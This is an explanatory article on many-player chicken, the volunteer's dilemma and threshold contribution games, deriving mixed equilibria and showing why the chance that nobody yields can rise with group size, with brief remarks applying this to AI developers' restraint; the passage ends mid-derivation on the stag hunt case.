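# Many-player chicken and the volunteer's dilemma: why voluntary restraint can fail as the number of players grows

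## Chicken, the volunteer's dilemma and mixed equilibrium

Chicken and the volunteer's dilemma are models in game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. In both, people face a bad outcome that they will escape if somebody backs down or steps forward, but doing so involves some sacrifice, so everyone would rather somebody else did it. Writers have used the models for nuclear standoffs, for bystanders at an emergency and for animals that stand guard while the rest of the group feeds. The best-known result, on the usual analysis, is that adding people who could step forward makes it more likely that nobody does.

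In every version of the game, each player chooses whether to yield or hold out. Yielding means backing down, volunteering or showing restraint at some loss to oneself, and holding out means not doing so. A player's payoff is a number that measures how much an outcome is worth to them, on a scale where payoffs can be averaged.

### Two drivers

The name "chicken" comes from a contest in which two drivers head straight at each other. The one who swerves is the chicken, and if neither swerves both may die. The table below shows a version with payoffs chosen for easy arithmetic. In each cell, Row's payoff is on the left and Column's is on the right.

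| | Column yields | Column holds out |
|---|---|---|
| **Row yields** | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| **Row holds out** | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

If Column is going to swerve, Row gets 1 by driving on and 0 by swerving, so he should drive on. If Column is going to drive on, Row loses 1 by swerving and 10 by driving on, so he should swerve. The same is true for Column, so each driver's best choice is the opposite of the other's. There are therefore two outcomes in which neither driver would want to change his choice alone: Row swerves and Column drives on, or Column swerves and Row drives on.

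Game theorists call such an outcome a Nash equilibrium, after John Nash, who introduced the idea in *Equilibrium Points in N-Person Games* (1950). In *The Nash equilibrium*, Holt and Roth (2004) test for one by imagining that all the players announce their choices at the same time. The choices are an equilibrium if no player then wants to change their own. Two drivers who both announce that they will swerve are not in equilibrium, because each would now rather drive on.

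An equilibrium need not be good for anybody, and people need not reach it. Holt and Roth describe several ways to read the idea: as advice that remains good for each player so long as the others follow theirs, as a resting point for people who adjust by trial and error, or as an agreement that needs no outside enforcement. The first reading is hard to apply to chicken, because an adviser could recommend either equilibrium, the drivers want opposite ones, and the payoffs give no reason to choose one over the other. Nash (1951), in *Non-Cooperative Games*, assumed that players act separately and do not communicate, so the drivers cannot talk it over either.

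### Why a player who randomises must be indifferent

Chicken has one more equilibrium, in which both drivers choose at random. Each uses a mixed strategy, which gives every available choice a probability, rather than a pure strategy, which is a definite choice. Holt and Roth's examples of mixed strategies are an inspector who audits at random and a poker player who sometimes bluffs. Let p be the probability that a player yields and q = 1 − p the probability that he holds out.

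Suppose Column holds out with probability q. If Row yields, he gets 0 when Column yields and −1 when Column holds out, for an average of −q. If Row holds out, he gets 1 when Column yields and −10 when Column holds out, for an average of 1 − 11q. If one option has a higher average, Row should choose it every time, because any chance of choosing the other would lower his payoff. Randomising can therefore be a best reply only when the two averages are equal, so −q = 1 − 11q and q = 1/10.

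The same calculation applies to Column. Each driver therefore swerves nine times in ten, and they crash one time in a hundred. Each gets −0.1 on average, which is worse than the 0 each would get if both swerved.

In this equilibrium, Row has no reason to prefer holding out exactly one time in ten, because every mixture earns Row the same −0.1 when Column holds out at that rate. But if Row held out at any other rate, Column would do better by always swerving or always holding out, and would stop randomising. If the payoff from a crash were −100 for each driver instead of −10, q would fall to one in a hundred.

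Few people, governments or companies would make such decisions by rolling dice, but the probabilities can be interpreted in other ways. Holt and Roth mention a large population from which players are drawn at random, where p is the share of people who yield. John Harsanyi showed in 1973 that the probabilities can also represent players' uncertainty about each other. Each driver knows what he will do because he knows his own payoffs, but his opponent doesn't know those payoffs and can only assign probabilities to his choice.

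### One call is enough

The sociologist Andreas Diekmann extended the problem to groups of any size. His *Volunteer's Dilemma* (1985) describes a collective good that a single volunteer can provide for everybody, at some personal sacrifice. An online game theory glossary, in an entry also titled *Volunteer's Dilemma*, illustrates it with an example from the writer William Poundstone. The electricity has gone off in a whole neighbourhood. The company will send someone if at least one household calls, but calling is a bit of a nuisance. Every household can see that the whole street is dark, and can suppose that somebody else has already called.

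Let n be the number of players, b what each of them gains if at least one yields, and c what a player gives up by yielding, with 0 < c < b. All players choose at the same time. *Conceptualizing ‘Cooperation’ and ‘Defection’ in the Volunteer’s Dilemma* (Raub, 2022) sets out the payoffs, which in this notation are as follows.

| | No other player yields | At least one other player yields |
|---|---|---|
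| **Yield** | b − c | b − c |
| **Hold out** | 0 | b |

Yielding is the safe choice because it gives a player b − c whatever the others do. Holding out is a gamble that gives b if someone else yields and nothing if no one does. A second player who yields also bears the full cost c but adds no further benefit.

The glossary's numbers correspond to b = 5 and c = 1. Suppose ten households live on the street. If nobody calls, everyone gets 0, and any household could have got 4 by calling. If two or more call, each caller gets 4 and could have got 5 by not calling. If exactly one calls, the caller gets 4 and would get 0 by not calling, while each of the others gets 5 and would get 4 by calling too. Only the last case is a pure equilibrium. The game with n players therefore has n pure equilibria, each with a different player as the only yielder, so this street has ten.

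In each of the ten equilibria, the households together gain 49 (ten times 5, less 1 for the call), and no other outcome would make one household better off without making another worse off. The equilibria differ only in which household calls, and because every household has the same payoffs, nothing in the description of the game singles one out. Raub calls this a bargaining problem, since each player prefers the equilibria in which another player volunteers. On a street of ten, each household is equally happy with nine of the equilibria and worse off in the one where it calls, so the glossary's statement that each player prefers a different equilibrium is right only for two players.

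The pure equilibria are also awkward because they require players in identical positions to act differently. If identical players must behave alike, only the symmetric mixed equilibrium remains, in which all yield with the same probability. For two households, we can find it with the indifference argument. A household that calls gets 4. A household that holds out gets 5 if its neighbour calls, so its average is 5(1 − q), where q is the chance that the neighbour holds out. The two are equal when q is one fifth, which is c divided by b, the cost ratio r. Both households hold out, and the street stays dark, one time in 25. With more households, the same condition applies to the chance that all the others hold out, so the calculation depends on the size of the group.

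### A poor return

In the mixed equilibrium, a player's average payoff is no higher than what he could get for certain by yielding. Yielding always gives him b − c, and he is indifferent between his two choices when he randomises, so his average payoff is also b − c. Diekmann pointed this out in 1985, and it is one reason why theorists have not agreed on what a rational player should do.

Raub sets out a disagreement about how rational players should act. Harsanyi's 1977 theory of rational play implies that everyone should yield, because a player who cannot expect more than his guaranteed payoff may as well take the guarantee. But universal yielding is not an equilibrium, since a household that expects nine others to telephone has no reason to do so itself. Theorists who want the solution to be an equilibrium that treats identical players identically end up with the mixed equilibrium instead.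 Research on group size has generally started from there, but this is a choice of assumption that the payoffs alone do not force.

Diekmann also considered a possible solution that the writer Douglas Hofstadter called "superrationality", in which each player picks the probability that he would want every player to pick. Each of the two households would then call nine times in ten, rather than eight times in ten as in equilibrium, and the average payoff would rise from 4 to 4.05. This small improvement is unstable, because a household whose neighbour calls nine times in ten gets an average of 4.5 by never calling. Diekmann concluded that the question has a definite answer only when players can communicate freely.

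Diekmann and most later authors call volunteering "cooperation" and not volunteering "defection". Raub thinks these labels are misleading, because cooperation should mean something a sensible group would agree on, and no sensible group would agree that all ten households should call the electricity company. The complaint is fair, because too many players can yield in this game as well as too few.

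Diekmann was interested in cases where nobody volunteers. He connected them with "diffusion of responsibility", the term the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané used in 1968 for the way the presence of other witnesses to an emergency weakens each person's sense of responsibility to act. Diekmann's players can all fail to act without this effect, while each weighs their own costs and benefits correctly.

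### From two drivers to many

With n = 2, the volunteer's dilemma has the same best replies as chicken. In both games, each player does best to hold out if the other yields and to yield if the other holds out. The games differ in the payoff from yielding. A driver who swerves does better if the other driver also swerves (0 against −1), while a household that calls gets b − c whether or not the other calls.

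That pattern also defines chicken for many players. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997, revised 2025) follows a classification by the philosopher Luc Bovens, in which a many-player game is chicken if a player does better by yielding when few of the others yield and by holding out when most of them yield. In the volunteer's dilemma, "few" means none. Where several players must yield, a player may also hold out because he thinks too few others will join him.

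According to the encyclopedia, self-interested players who cannot predict one another might all fail to volunteer when a group needs "a few volunteers." Where one volunteer is enough, though, players could not keep expecting that nobody will volunteer, because anyone convinced that nobody else will call has a strong reason to call.

### Prisoner's dilemma and stag hunt

People often describe any failure of restraint as a prisoner's dilemma, after a story about two arrested robbers. Each robber does better by confessing, whatever the other does, yet if both confess they end up worse off than if both had kept silent. Chicken becomes this game if the crash is mild, say a loss of 0.5 for each driver instead of 10. A driver whose opponent holds out then loses 1 by swerving and only 0.5 by holding out, so he holds out. He also holds out if his opponent swerves, as before. The only equilibrium is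 therefore the one in which both hold out.

If the crash is still mild but each driver gets 2 instead of 0 when both yield, each does best to make the same choice as the other. This game is called the stag hunt. In the usual story, two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either can catch a hare alone.

| Game | Best reply if the other yields | Best reply if the other holds out | Pure equilibria |
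|---|---|---|---|
| Chicken | Hold out | Yield | One yields and the other holds out (two of these) |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Hold out | Hold out | Both hold out |
| Stag hunt | Yield | Hold out | Both yield, or both hold out |

These differences affect which remedies might help. Suppose a rival promises to yield and everyone believes him. In a stag hunt, the promise gives the other players a good reason to yield too. In a prisoner's dilemma, it does not change their best choice. In chicken, it gives them a reason to hold out, so reassurance does harm if the aim is to have more than one player yield.

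The obstacle to yielding also differs from game to game. In the stag hunt it is doubt about the other player. With the encyclopedia's payoffs (4 each for a shared stag, 3 for a hare, 0 for waiting for the stag alone), a hunter who thinks his partner is equally likely to stay or leave averages 2 by waiting for the stag, but gets 3 for certain by hunting hares. Doubt alone can thus keep both hunters from the outcome they both prefer. In the prisoner's dilemma the obstacle is the payoffs themselves, although Holt and Roth note that people in experiments often cooperate to some degree where the equilibrium has everyone defecting. They still find the equilibrium concept useful because it shows where cooperation will be hard to sustain. In chicken and the volunteer's dilemma, the players may have no doubts about each other and all want to avoid the disaster, but still not know which of them should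 yield.

Frontier developers, the companies and laboratories that train AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far, may face this kind of choice. Each may gain if its rivals slow down and lose if it slows down alone. This could be true in any of the games in the table. The game would be chicken only if a developer that expected no rival to slow down would still rather slow down alone than have nobody slow down.

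## Why the chance that nobody yields can rise with the number of players

In the mixed equilibrium, a street of two households stays dark one time in 25 because nobody calls. Each additional household makes this outcome more likely, an effect known as the group-size paradox.

### The formula

Suppose each of n players holds out with probability q, independently of the others. A player who yields gets b − c. A player who holds out gets b unless the other n − 1 players all hold out too, which happens with probability q^(n−1), so his average is b(1 − q^(n−1)). The two payoffs are equal when

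b − c = b − b × q^(n−1), which means q^(n−1) = c/b = r.

Taking the root gives q = r^(1/(n−1)). This is the only solution, because q^(n−1) increases from 0 to 1 as q does, so it equals r only once. Diekmann published this solution in 1985.

A player is pivotal when all the others hold out, because his choice then decides whether the bad outcome happens. So in equilibrium, each player has a chance r of being pivotal, whatever the size of the group.

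The bad outcome happens if all n players hold out. The probability of that, the failure probability, is

q^n = q × q^(n−1) = q × r = r^(n/(n−1)).

As n grows, the exponent 1/(n−1) shrinks towards 0, so q rises towards 1 and the failure probability rises towards r. The table gives the values for r = 0.2, the cost ratio on the dark street.

| Players | Chance that each yields | Average number who yield | Chance that nobody yields |
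|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 1.60 | 4% |
| 3 | 55% | 1.66 | 9% |
| 5 | 33% | 1.66 | 13% |
| 10 | 16% | 1.64 | 17% |
| 50 | 3% | 1.62 | 19% |
| Limit | 0% | 1.61 | 20% |

A household with no neighbours would always call, since c is less than b. The first few neighbours account for most of the rise in the chance that nobody calls, and going from ten households to ten thousand adds only about three percentage points.

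These figures hold b and c constant as the group grows. Weesie and Franzen (1998) state this assumption explicitly in *Cost Sharing in a Volunteer's Dilemma*. If each player also had less to gain in a larger group, r would rise and failure would be even more likely.

### Why the extra players do not make up for it

If ten households each called 80% of the time, as households do on a street of two, the street would stay dark in about one in ten million blackouts. But then no household would have a reason to call, because each could be almost certain that somebody else would. Calling is worth the nuisance only if there is at least a one-in-five chance that nobody else will call. When more neighbours arrive, each household has to call less often until that chance is back at one in five.

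For any one household, the chance that nobody else on the street calls is therefore one in five, whether it has one neighbour or ninety-nine. The chance that nobody calls at all still rises with the number of households, because each household becomes less likely to call. When all the others stay silent, the remaining household calls 80% of the time on a street of two, but only 16% of the time on a street of ten.

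The average number of calls stays between 1.6 and 1.7 throughout the table, but with more households the number varies more from one occasion to the next. Two households that each call four times in five will usually make one or two calls between them. Fifty households that each call about one time in thirty will sometimes make four, and one time in five they will make none.

Players who randomise need not fail more often in large groups. Raub shows that under Hofstadter's superrational rule, the best one that all players could share, q^(n−1) equals r/n instead of r. Ten households would then each call 35% of the time, the street would stay dark only 1.3% of the time, and each household's average payoff would be about 4.58 instead of 4. In very large groups the failure probability would fall towards zero. The two rules differ because a selfish household counts only its own gain from the call,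 while the best common rule counts the gain to all n. The paradox comes from this difference in incentives, which can take effect because the households have no way to coordinate.

### Who bears the added risk

Each player's expected payoff is b − c for any n. Suppose b = 5 and c = 1. A street of ten households is more likely to stay dark than a street of two, which lowers each household's expected payoff by 0.64. But each household also calls much less often, which raises it by the same amount, so the expected payoff stays at 4.

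Outsiders who suffer from the darkness, such as a visitor who trips on an unlit step, get no such compensation. The visitor's risk rises from 4% to 17%, and he saves no effort because he was never going to make the call. If his injury is serious, adding players can do great harm even though no player has a reason to complain.

Outsiders can also gain when nobody yields. Diekmann (1993), in *Cooperation in an Asymmetric Volunteer's Dilemma Game*, describes a price cartel in which one firm has undercut the agreed price. Every other member wants somebody to punish it, but punishing is costly. If nobody does, the cartel's customers pay less, so they should prefer a large cartel, where punishment can be less likely. Raub makes the more general point that judging what players do in such games may require considering the effects on third parties.

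The players' own stake also determines whether they face a volunteer's dilemma. Archetti (2009), in *Cooperation as a volunteer's dilemma and the strategy of conflict*, imagines ten herders with ten cows each, on a pasture that a hundred cows would ruin. If each herder would lose more from the ruin than from keeping one cow at home, each wants somebody to keep a cow at home, and the game is a volunteer's dilemma. If the ruin would hurt only later generations, no herder has a selfish reason to hold back, even if he is certain that nobody else will. The pasture is then always ruined, and the group-size formula does not apply.

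### How likely failure can become

The failure probability is r × q, and q is less than 1, so the failure probability is always below r. In Archetti's basic example, each member of a group will spend ten years in jail unless at least one confesses, in which case each confessor serves one year and the rest go free. The cost ratio r is therefore 0.1. Two prisoners both stay silent 1% of the time, and ten prisoners all stay silent just under 8% of the time. The probability stays below 10% however many prisoners there are.

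If the loss is a thousand times the cost of yielding, the players fail less than once in a thousand times, however many there are. Group size still matters in relative terms, because two such players would fail only once in a million times. This is reassuring for the players, whose average loss from failure is always smaller than the cost of yielding once. It is much less reassuring for outsiders, because b in the formula includes only what one player gains. The chance that nobody prevents a catastrophe for millions of people can therefore still be near 20% if each player's share of the loss is only five times the cost of preventing it.

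Archetti concludes that making the bad outcome worse for the players makes it less likely, which he admits is counterintuitive. He calls this brinkmanship, a term he takes from the economist Thomas Schelling's work on deliberate risk. His example is a group of people who dump waste that any one of them could clean up at a small cost. If the waste were more toxic, somebody would be more likely to clean it up, so one member could make cleanup more likely by making his own waste more toxic, provided the others knew. The players would be no worse off on average, because each would still expect to lose c in equilibrium, the same amount he would lose by cleaning up the waste himself.

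On the street of ten, raising each household's loss from 5 to 50 cuts the failure probability from 17% to 1.3%. This matches the result of the best common rule with the original loss of 5, because each household now stands to lose as much as the whole street did before.

Whether brinkmanship helps outsiders depends on how it changes their losses. If a policy makes the disaster ten times worse for everybody, the average damage (its probability times its size) falls by nine tenths in a group of two. In a group of ten it falls by less than a quarter, because the disaster becomes about thirteen times rarer but ten times worse. A fine that all the players must pay if nobody yields would be better, since it raises their stake without increasing the harm to outsiders. Reducing what a player loses by yielding would also be better, since halving c lowers r as much as doubling b does and makes the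 disaster no worse for anybody.

### When yielders share the cost

In the standard game, a second yielder bears the full c without adding any benefit. Often, though, the burden is lighter when several people share it. Weesie and Franzen give the examples of bystanders who step in together against an attacker, volunteers who paint a community centre, and diners who complain about a smoker. In their version of the game, m yielders split c equally, so each bears c/m.

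Each pure equilibrium still has exactly one volunteer. *Quantum Volunteer's Dilemma* (Koh, Kumar and Goh, 2024) sets out the case with b = 2 and c = 1, where a player who joins a lone volunteer lowers his own payoff from 2 to 1.5.

The mixed equilibrium does change. A player now compares the chance of being pivotal with the average share he would have to pay, so that

b × q^(n−1) = c × (1 − q^n) / (n × p).

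The right-hand side is c times the average of 1/m, where m is the number of players who yield, including the player himself. It is always below c, so players yield more often and fail less often than in the standard game. Weesie and Franzen calculate that sharing raises the chance of success by at most about 20 percentage points in a group of two and 21 in a very large one.

They also prove that failure still rises with n. Even when the players who yield split the cost, each share stays substantial because few players yield. With r = 0.2, an average of only 2.7 players yield even in an enormous group, and a player who yields can expect to bear about a third of the full cost, which is enough to keep most players waiting for somebody else.

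Sharing the cost also widens the gap between the players' interests and those of outsiders. With b = 5 and c = 1, a household that can split the cost has an average payoff of 4.44 on a street of two and 4.62 on a street of ten, so it gains from having more neighbours. But the chance of a dark street rises from 1.2% to 5.7%.

Instead of dividing the cost, yielders could draw lots to choose one of them to bear all of it. Each yielder's average cost is the same either way, so the choice doesn't matter to people who care only about averages. Weesie and Franzen show that people who dislike risk yield more often when the cost is divided, while people who like risk yield more often under a lottery. They add that people tend to avoid risk when they stand to gain and seek it when they stand to lose. If so, division should work better for producing something good, and a lottery for preventing something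 bad. They did not test this prediction.

A larger group can be safer only if the cost to each yielder falls faster than it would under an equal split. *The Volunteer's Dilemma with Cost Synergies* (2025) assumes that this cost falls exponentially with the number of yielders. Players still become less willing to yield as the group grows, but the chance of success can rise if the cost is low enough to begin with. The last column below uses a cost of this kind: 0.2b for a lone yielder, 0.04b each for two, 0.008b each for three, and so on.

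| Players | Failure if each yielder pays c | Failure if yielders split c | Failure if costs fall exponentially |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.0% | 1.2% | 0.23% |
| 3 | 8.9% | 2.8% | 0.27% |
| 5 | 13.4% | 4.4% | 0.20% |
| 10 | 16.7% | 5.7% | 0.11% |
| Limit | 20.0% | 7.0% | 0.03% |

The chance of failure in the last column rises slightly from two players to three and then falls. In a very large group, about eight players yield on average, because each expects enough others to yield to make the loss from yielding almost zero. The result depends heavily on how much a lone yielder loses. If a lone yielder loses 0.5b and two lose 0.25b each, the chance of failure instead rises from 11% with two players towards 25% in a very large group.

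It is a strong assumption that each volunteer's burden falls this steeply as more people volunteer. It may hold for whistle-blowers, since an employer can punish one complainant much more easily than twenty, but it does not hold for a job of fixed size, such as painting a wall, where ten people together still have to paint the whole wall.

### Is the mixed equilibrium a credible prediction?

All these numbers depend on players using the equilibrium probabilities, and it is not obvious why they would. Like a driver in chicken, a household that expects each of its nine neighbours to call 16% of the time does equally well whether or not it calls, and it has no reason to keep its neighbours indifferent.

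A small mistake about how often the neighbours call can also change a household's best choice. A household would need to know that rate very accurately to be indifferent between calling and staying silent. If each neighbour calls 20% of the time, the chance that all nine stay silent is 13%, and the household does best never to call. If each calls 10% of the time, the chance is 39%, and the household does best always to call.

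Under Harsanyi's 1977 theory everyone yields, so the probability of failure is zero at any group size and there is no paradox. The players expect a payoff of b − c under either theory, so which one is right matters mainly to outsiders, who face no risk under Harsanyi's theory and a 17% risk under the other.

The best defence of the mixed equilibrium starts from anonymity, the requirement that a solution not depend on how the players are numbered. Suppose a theory of rational play told household 3 to call and the others to stay silent. If somebody renumbered the houses, a different family would have to call, though nobody's payoffs had changed. A theory that uses only the payoffs cannot allow that, so it must give every household the same advice. Neither universal calling nor universal silence is an equilibrium, so the only shared advice that no household would gain by ignoring is to call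 with the equilibrium probability. Diekmann notes that theories which require anonymity therefore select the mixed equilibrium. One of them is the theory that Harsanyi, who is also cited on the other side of the argument, published with Reinhard Selten in 1988.

Under this defence, 16% is an expectation that households hold about one another, not a probability that each must choose to keep its neighbours indifferent. It is the only expectation that identical households could all hold without giving everyone a reason to act against it. The private differences in payoffs that Harsanyi described in 1973 can also give each household a definite reason for its choice.

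The argument is sound for players who are indistinguishable and all reason from the same theory, but few groups are like that. If everyone on the street knows that one household always deals with the electricity company, the others can leave it to them, and the argument for the symmetric solution no longer applies. Harsanyi's objection, however, is weaker than it looks, because it relies on the equilibrium's expected payoff being no higher than the guaranteed b − c. Weesie and Franzen point out that the payoff is higher with shared costs. The chance that nobody volunteers still rises with group size in that version, so the paradox does not depend on the equilibrium's low payoff.

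Rubinstein (1991), in *Comments on the Interpretation of Game Theory*, treats game theory as a study of the concepts people use when they reason about conflict, not as an attempt to predict behaviour. On this more modest reading, the formula shows that a group of sensible people can fail more often as it grows, even if nobody in it is confused or callous, but it does not predict that any given group will.

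The prediction that larger groups are more likely to have nobody yield is more fragile than the prediction that individuals yield less often in them. It holds only if individual willingness falls far enough to outweigh the added players. With r = 0.2, a street of ten is more likely to stay dark than a street of two only if the ten households each call less than about 28% of the time. The equilibrium rate is 16%, so the effect would disappear if people were moderately more public-spirited than the theory assumes. *Fact-Finding in Social Networks* (2025) describes both predictions as fairly robust to changes in the game, but notes that experiments typically support only the one about individuals.

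## How many must yield: one, several or all

In the dark street example, one call is enough. Suppose instead that the electricity company sends nobody until three households have called, because a single call may mean only a blown fuse. A household that calls may now waste its effort, because fewer than two others might call. Yielding is safe when one yielder can avert the bad outcome, but when several are needed, both yielding and holding out are risky.

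Palfrey and Rosenthal (1984), in *Participation and the provision of discrete public goods*, analysed games in which each player makes either a fixed contribution or none, and everybody benefits if enough players contribute. Here, contributing means yielding. Let k be the number who must yield. If at least k of the n players yield, each player gains b. A player who yields loses c whether or not enough others yield. The volunteer's dilemma is the case k = 1.

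### The equilibrium condition

A player is pivotal when exactly k − 1 of the other n − 1 players yield. If fewer do, his yielding is not enough to avert the bad outcome, and if more do, they avert it without him. When each of the others yields with probability p, the chance that he is pivotal is

C(n−1, k−1) × p^(k−1) × (1−p)^(n−k),

where C(n−1, k−1) is the number of ways to pick k − 1 players out of n − 1. Yielding brings him b times this chance, on average, and costs him c. He is therefore indifferent when the chance equals the cost ratio r. With k = 1, the condition becomes q^(n−1) = r, as before.

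In the volunteer's dilemma, the chance of being pivotal falls as the others become more willing to yield. When k is above 1 and below n, the chance is close to zero if the others almost never or almost always yield, and it is highest at p = (k−1)/(n−1). Suppose three of the five households on a street must call and r = 0.2. If each of the other four calls 10% of the time, or 90% of the time, the chance that exactly two of them call is about 5%. This is below r, so a household does best to stay silent. If each calls half the time, the chance is 37.5%, and the household should call. The chance equals 20% at one value of p below one half and at another above it, so there are two mixed equilibria.

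The payoffs below assume b = 5 and c = 1. Unless a source is named, the figures in the rest of this section come from solving the condition numerically, not from published results.

| Equilibrium | Chance that each calls | Chance that the street stays dark | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody calls | 0% | 100% | 0 |
| Lower mixed | 24% | 91% | 0.23 |
| Upper mixed | 76% | 9% | 3.77 |

Everyone staying silent is now an equilibrium, because a household that expects no one else to call would take on the burden of calling and achieve nothing. Households may therefore hold out because they are sure that nobody else will act, whereas people in the volunteer's dilemma hold out because somebody else may.

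The game also has pure equilibria in which exactly three households call. Each caller is then pivotal, and neither of the other two households has a reason to call. Palfrey and Rosenthal showed that there is always an equilibrium in which the efficient number of players contribute. This street has ten such equilibria, one for each set of three callers, so the households still have to settle who will call.

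The lower mixed equilibrium is a tipping point. If households call slightly more than 24% of the time, each becomes more likely to be pivotal and has a reason to call, which raises the rate further. If they call slightly less often, the rate falls towards zero. Around the upper equilibrium, small changes correct themselves, because extra calls make each household less likely to be pivotal. Nöldeke and Peña (2020), in *Group size and collective action in a binary contribution game*, concentrate on the upper equilibrium partly for this reason. It is also the best symmetric equilibrium for identical players. But it does not exist if r is above 0.375, because the chance of being pivotal on this street never exceeds 37.5%. The only symmetric equilibrium is then the one in which nobody calls.

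Palfrey and Rosenthal also considered a rule that refunds contributions when too few people contribute. It leaves only one mixed equilibrium and removes the tipping point, because players no longer lose anything by yielding when too few others do. But with five players, k = 3 and r = 0.2, the refund raises the rate of yielding only from 76.0% to 76.7% and lowers the failure probability from 9.4% to 8.6%. Near the upper equilibrium, players hold out mainly because they expect enough others to yield, and the refund doesn't remove that incentive.

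### What an extra player adds

On a street of four households, "at least three must yield" and "at most one may hold out" are the same rule. When r = 0.2, the failure probability in the upper equilibrium is 3.3%. The two rules differ once a fifth household arrives. If three yielders are still enough, the failure probability rises to 9.4%. If there can still be only one holdout, four households must yield, and the failure probability falls slightly to 3.2%.

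Whether a larger group is more likely to fail therefore depends on whether the added player has to yield or is just one more person who could. A new AI developer could be in either position, depending on how many developers must slow down to prevent the harm.

### A fixed number of yielders

Nöldeke and Peña studied the first case, with k fixed above 1 and below n. They proved that in the best symmetric equilibrium, each player yields less often and the chance of success falls as the group grows. The table shows this effect for k = 3 and r = 0.2.

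| Players | Chance that each yields | Failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 92% | 3.3% |
| 5 | 76% | 9.4% |
| 6 | 63% | 13.9% |
| 10 | 36% | 23.1% |
| 50 | 7% | 33.4% |
| Limit | 0% | 35.7% |

The group-size paradox therefore still holds, and it is worse than in the volunteer's dilemma, where the failure probability at this cost ratio never exceeds 20%. Larger groups also leave the players worse off, whereas in the volunteer's dilemma only outsiders bear the added risk. With k = 3, b = 5 and c = 1, each player's expected payoff falls from 3.91 with four players to 3.48 with ten, and approaches 3.21 as the group grows further.

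In equilibrium, each player must face the same chance, r, that exactly two others yield, whatever the size of the group. But the chance that fewer than two others yield can vary, and it rises from 1.8% in a group of four to nearly 16% in a very large one. This is because the number of yielders is less predictable when many people each yield rarely than when a few people each yield nearly always. When k = 1, a player is pivotal if no one else yields, and since the number of others who yield can't be lower than zero, this source of loss is absent.

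A simple identity links the payoff to the chance of success. A player's average payoff is b times the chance of success, less c times the chance that he yields. Dividing by b and rearranging gives

chance of success = average payoff / b + r × p.

Both terms on the right fall as the group grows, so the chance of success must fall too. Hindriks and Pancs (2002) had called the effect of group size indeterminate. Nöldeke and Peña found that this is correct for the lower mixed equilibrium, where success can rise or fall, but not for the upper one. The result for the upper equilibrium is more useful, because the lower one is a tipping point where players are unlikely to remain.

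Larger groups can also lose the upper equilibrium. With k = 3 and r = 0.3, a group of eleven fails 57% of the time in that equilibrium. In a group of twelve, no common rate of yielding gives a player a 30% chance of being pivotal, so the only symmetric equilibrium is for everybody to hold out. Nöldeke and Peña give an example with k = 6 and r = 0.2, in which 22 is the largest group where identical players can sustain any yielding. With r = 0.2, the upper equilibrium exists in groups of every size if k is four or less, but disappears in large enough groups if k is five or more.

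Often the number who must yield grows with the group, as when a strike needs half the workforce. Palfrey and Rosenthal argued that if k is a fixed share of n, the mixed equilibria eventually disappear as n grows. If a bare majority must yield and r = 0.2, they are gone once the group has 17 members. Slower growth in k can be much less harmful when players differ. In *Organizing for Collective Action* (2024), Battaglini and Palfrey gave each player a private cost drawn from a range that starts at zero. Without any organisation, very large groups succeed almost certainly if k grows more slowly than n^(2/3), and cannot succeed if it grows faster. At a rate of n^(2/3), a group eight times as large needs four times as many people to yield. A large group with varied costs contains many people who can yield at almost no cost, whereas identical players all face the same c.

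### A fixed number of holdouts

In another example, the street shares a water tank during a drought. The tank will last until the rain comes if no more than one household waters its garden. A household that stops watering loses its plants, a loss of c, whether or not the tank runs dry. Each new household adds a garden, but the tank can still support only one. *The shirker's dilemma and the prospect of cooperation in large groups* (Peña, Heifetz and Nöldeke, 2024) analyses games with this kind of limit. One of its examples is a hacker who scans organisations for weak entry points that careless employees have left open, and attacks an organisation only if it has more than a certain number of them.

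A household is pivotal when exactly one other household waters its garden. If the others rarely water, adding more households makes each one more likely to be pivotal, which gives it a stronger reason to save water. Everybody has to water less often to bring that chance back down to r. Peña and colleagues proved that in the better of the two mixed equilibria, each player yields more often as the group grows, if r is low enough for the equilibrium to exist. The rate of yielding approaches 100% in very large groups if the equilibrium still exists at that size.

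This alone does not determine what happens to the tank, because there are also more gardens. The table shows the results for two cost ratios when the tank can support one holdout.

| Players | Each yields, r = 0.2 | Failure, r = 0.2 | Each yields, r = 0.36 | Failure, r = 0.36 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 4.0% | 64% | 13.0% |
| 3 | 89% | 3.5% | 76% | 14.0% |
| 5 | 94% | 3.2% | 86% | 15.2% |
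| 10 | 97% | 3.0% | 93% | 16.6% |
| Limit | 100% | 2.8% | 100% | 19.3% |

The extra households make failure less likely at the lower cost ratio, which reverses the group-size paradox, but more likely at the higher one. The identity shows why both are possible. Peña and colleagues proved that the average payoff falls as the group grows, but here p rises, so the two terms have opposite effects on the chance of success. In their calculations for groups of three to ten with one tolerated holdout, the chance of success rises with group size when r = 0.305 and falls when r = 0.31. A small error in estimating the cost of yielding could therefore lead to the wrong conclusion about whether newcomers help, though their effect is small near that point.

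Gains and losses can also be divided in the opposite way to the volunteer's dilemma. With r = 0.2, a longer street makes a visitor who depends on the tank slightly safer but leaves the households slightly worse off, because more of them give up their gardens. If b = 5 and c = 1, each household's expected payoff falls from 4 on a street of two towards 3.86 on a very long one.

In very large groups, failure becomes more likely if the tank can support more gardens. Peña and colleagues calculate that, with r = 0.1, the probability of success is 99.4% if the group can tolerate one holdout, but only 93.7% if it can tolerate four. The average number of holdouts rises from about 0.1 to about 2.1, which uses up much of the additional room, so the number exceeds the limit by chance more often.

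These low failure rates depend on the players reaching the better equilibrium, which becomes harder as the group grows. Everyone again does best to hold out if the others' probability of yielding is below a tipping point. With one tolerated holdout and r = 0.2, the tipping point is 11% for three players, 45% for five and 73% for ten. Ten households that each expect the others to save water two times in three will therefore all water their gardens, even though they would save water 97% of the time in the better equilibrium. Peña and colleagues show that in very large groups almost any starting point below universal yielding leads to universal holding out. When k is fixed, the tipping point instead falls as the group grows. With k = 3, it drops from 31% for four players to 11% for ten.

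### When everybody must yield

If the tank cannot support even one garden, every household must hold back (k = n) and the game is a stag hunt. A household that waters its garden empties the tank for itself as well as for the others, so it cannot gain by leaving the sacrifice to its neighbours, as it could in the volunteer's dilemma.

As in the two-player stag hunt, the obstacle is doubt about the others. A player is pivotal only if all n − 1 of them yield, which has probability p^(n−1), so yielding is worthwhile when

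p > r^(1/(n−1)).

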